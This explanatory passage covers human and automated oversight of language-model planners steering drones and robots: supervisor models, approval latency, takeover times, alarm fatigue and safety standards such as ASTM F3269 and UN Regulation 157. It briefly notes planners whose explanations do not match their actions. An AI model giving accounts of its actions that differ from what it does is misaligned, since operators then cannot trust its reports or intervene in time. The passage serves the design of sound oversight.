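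A supervising model may be able to recognise a failure without being able to correct it. Such a model is better suited to stopping the robot arm or asking for help than to writing replacement movements. Designers should also test the machine with and without the supervisor on tasks it already does well, because testing only on failures would not show where the supervisor makes performance worse.

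A supervisor also needs accurate reports. In DroneServer's longest mission, a scripted program with no language model completed a 37.8-minute flight despite losing its connection for four minutes. When language models supervised the same mission, six of the nine scored trials failed. Ramos Silva and Burke traced failures on multi-step missions partly to their own tools, which had data on only one leg of the mission but used terms that suited the whole mission. The models acted on these reports, and a planner that receives "mission complete" at the first corner has a good reason to change its plan.

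### Asking a person

A person can also approve each change of plan. If the operator takes three seconds to read and answer a request, a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 30 metres in that time. The drone that was 35 metres from an obstacle had to start braking within 2.25 seconds. Approval can work if the planner requests it well before the routes divide, or if the machine can stop and wait. The software also needs a safe default in case nobody answers, and it should check the scene again after approval because the scene may have changed since the request.

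Taking over the controls usually takes longer than pressing a button. In a 2017 driving simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers needed about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. People react faster in an emergency, but not always well. A pilot who takes over a drone halfway through a swerve has to work out how fast it is moving sideways and which side it can still reach. Without that information, the pilot may reverse direction too late and crash, just as the planner might. A display showing how long each option remains possible would help more than a sentence explaining the plan, especially when the planner's explanations don't match its actions.

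Even attentive supervisors can intervene too late. When Opus 4.6 was steering the robot dog, it judged that a small bin directly ahead was out of the way. The robot caught a leg in the bin and dragged the bin a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot. Supervisors can also become distracted, which is a common danger when a person has to watch a machine that rarely needs help. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking at her phone.

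Asking operators more often doesn't solve this. Suppose 1 in 100 changes of plan is dangerous, and a checker flags 95 percent of the dangerous ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 changes, it raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about five alarms in six are false. Operators who get mostly false alarms tend to respond more slowly or approve without looking, which is called alarm fatigue. Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007) and found that warning systems less than about 70 percent reliable were worse than having none.

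A planner that keeps switching back and forth makes the problem worse. The planner that picked its preferred strategy nine times in ten made about 3.4 switches in 100 seconds, so its operator would get about two requests a minute to review meaningless changes. Rules such as hysteresis should filter these out first, so that the operator decides only the few changes that matter.

Letting a person stop the machine is often more practical than requiring approval for every step. On DroneServer's real flights, a safety pilot stood by with a radio control that could override the language model. This doesn't delay the drone when nothing is wrong, but it depends on the pilot noticing danger in time, so the automatic limits have to work without the pilot.

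### Standards and rules

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 applies the Simplex idea to aircraft. It covers functions that are too complex to certify by the usual methods. These would include a language-model planner. A monitor watches the aircraft, and a switch hands control to a recovery function if the complex function threatens to break a safety limit. Developers have to show that the monitor, switch and recovery function are dependable, but not that the complex function is.

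Rules for operators and manufacturers put more weight on human control. In the United States, Part 107 of the aviation regulations, which covers small drones, makes the remote pilot responsible for the flight and requires the pilot to be able to direct the aircraft. Both requirements still apply when a language model plans the flight.

For cars, UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a vehicle in its lane without the driver's help. After such a system issues a takeover request, it must keep driving. If the driver doesn't respond, it must begin a manoeuvre that minimises risk, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. This wait can be much longer than the drone's 2.25 seconds only because the car can keep driving safely in the meantime.

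The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires that machines with "self-evolving" behaviour not act outside their defined task and area of movement. It is debatable whether this covers a planner whose model stays fixed but whose answers vary. For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation also allows a remote supervisor to use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, restart it or send it to a safe position, and not to steer it through a manoeuvre already under way.
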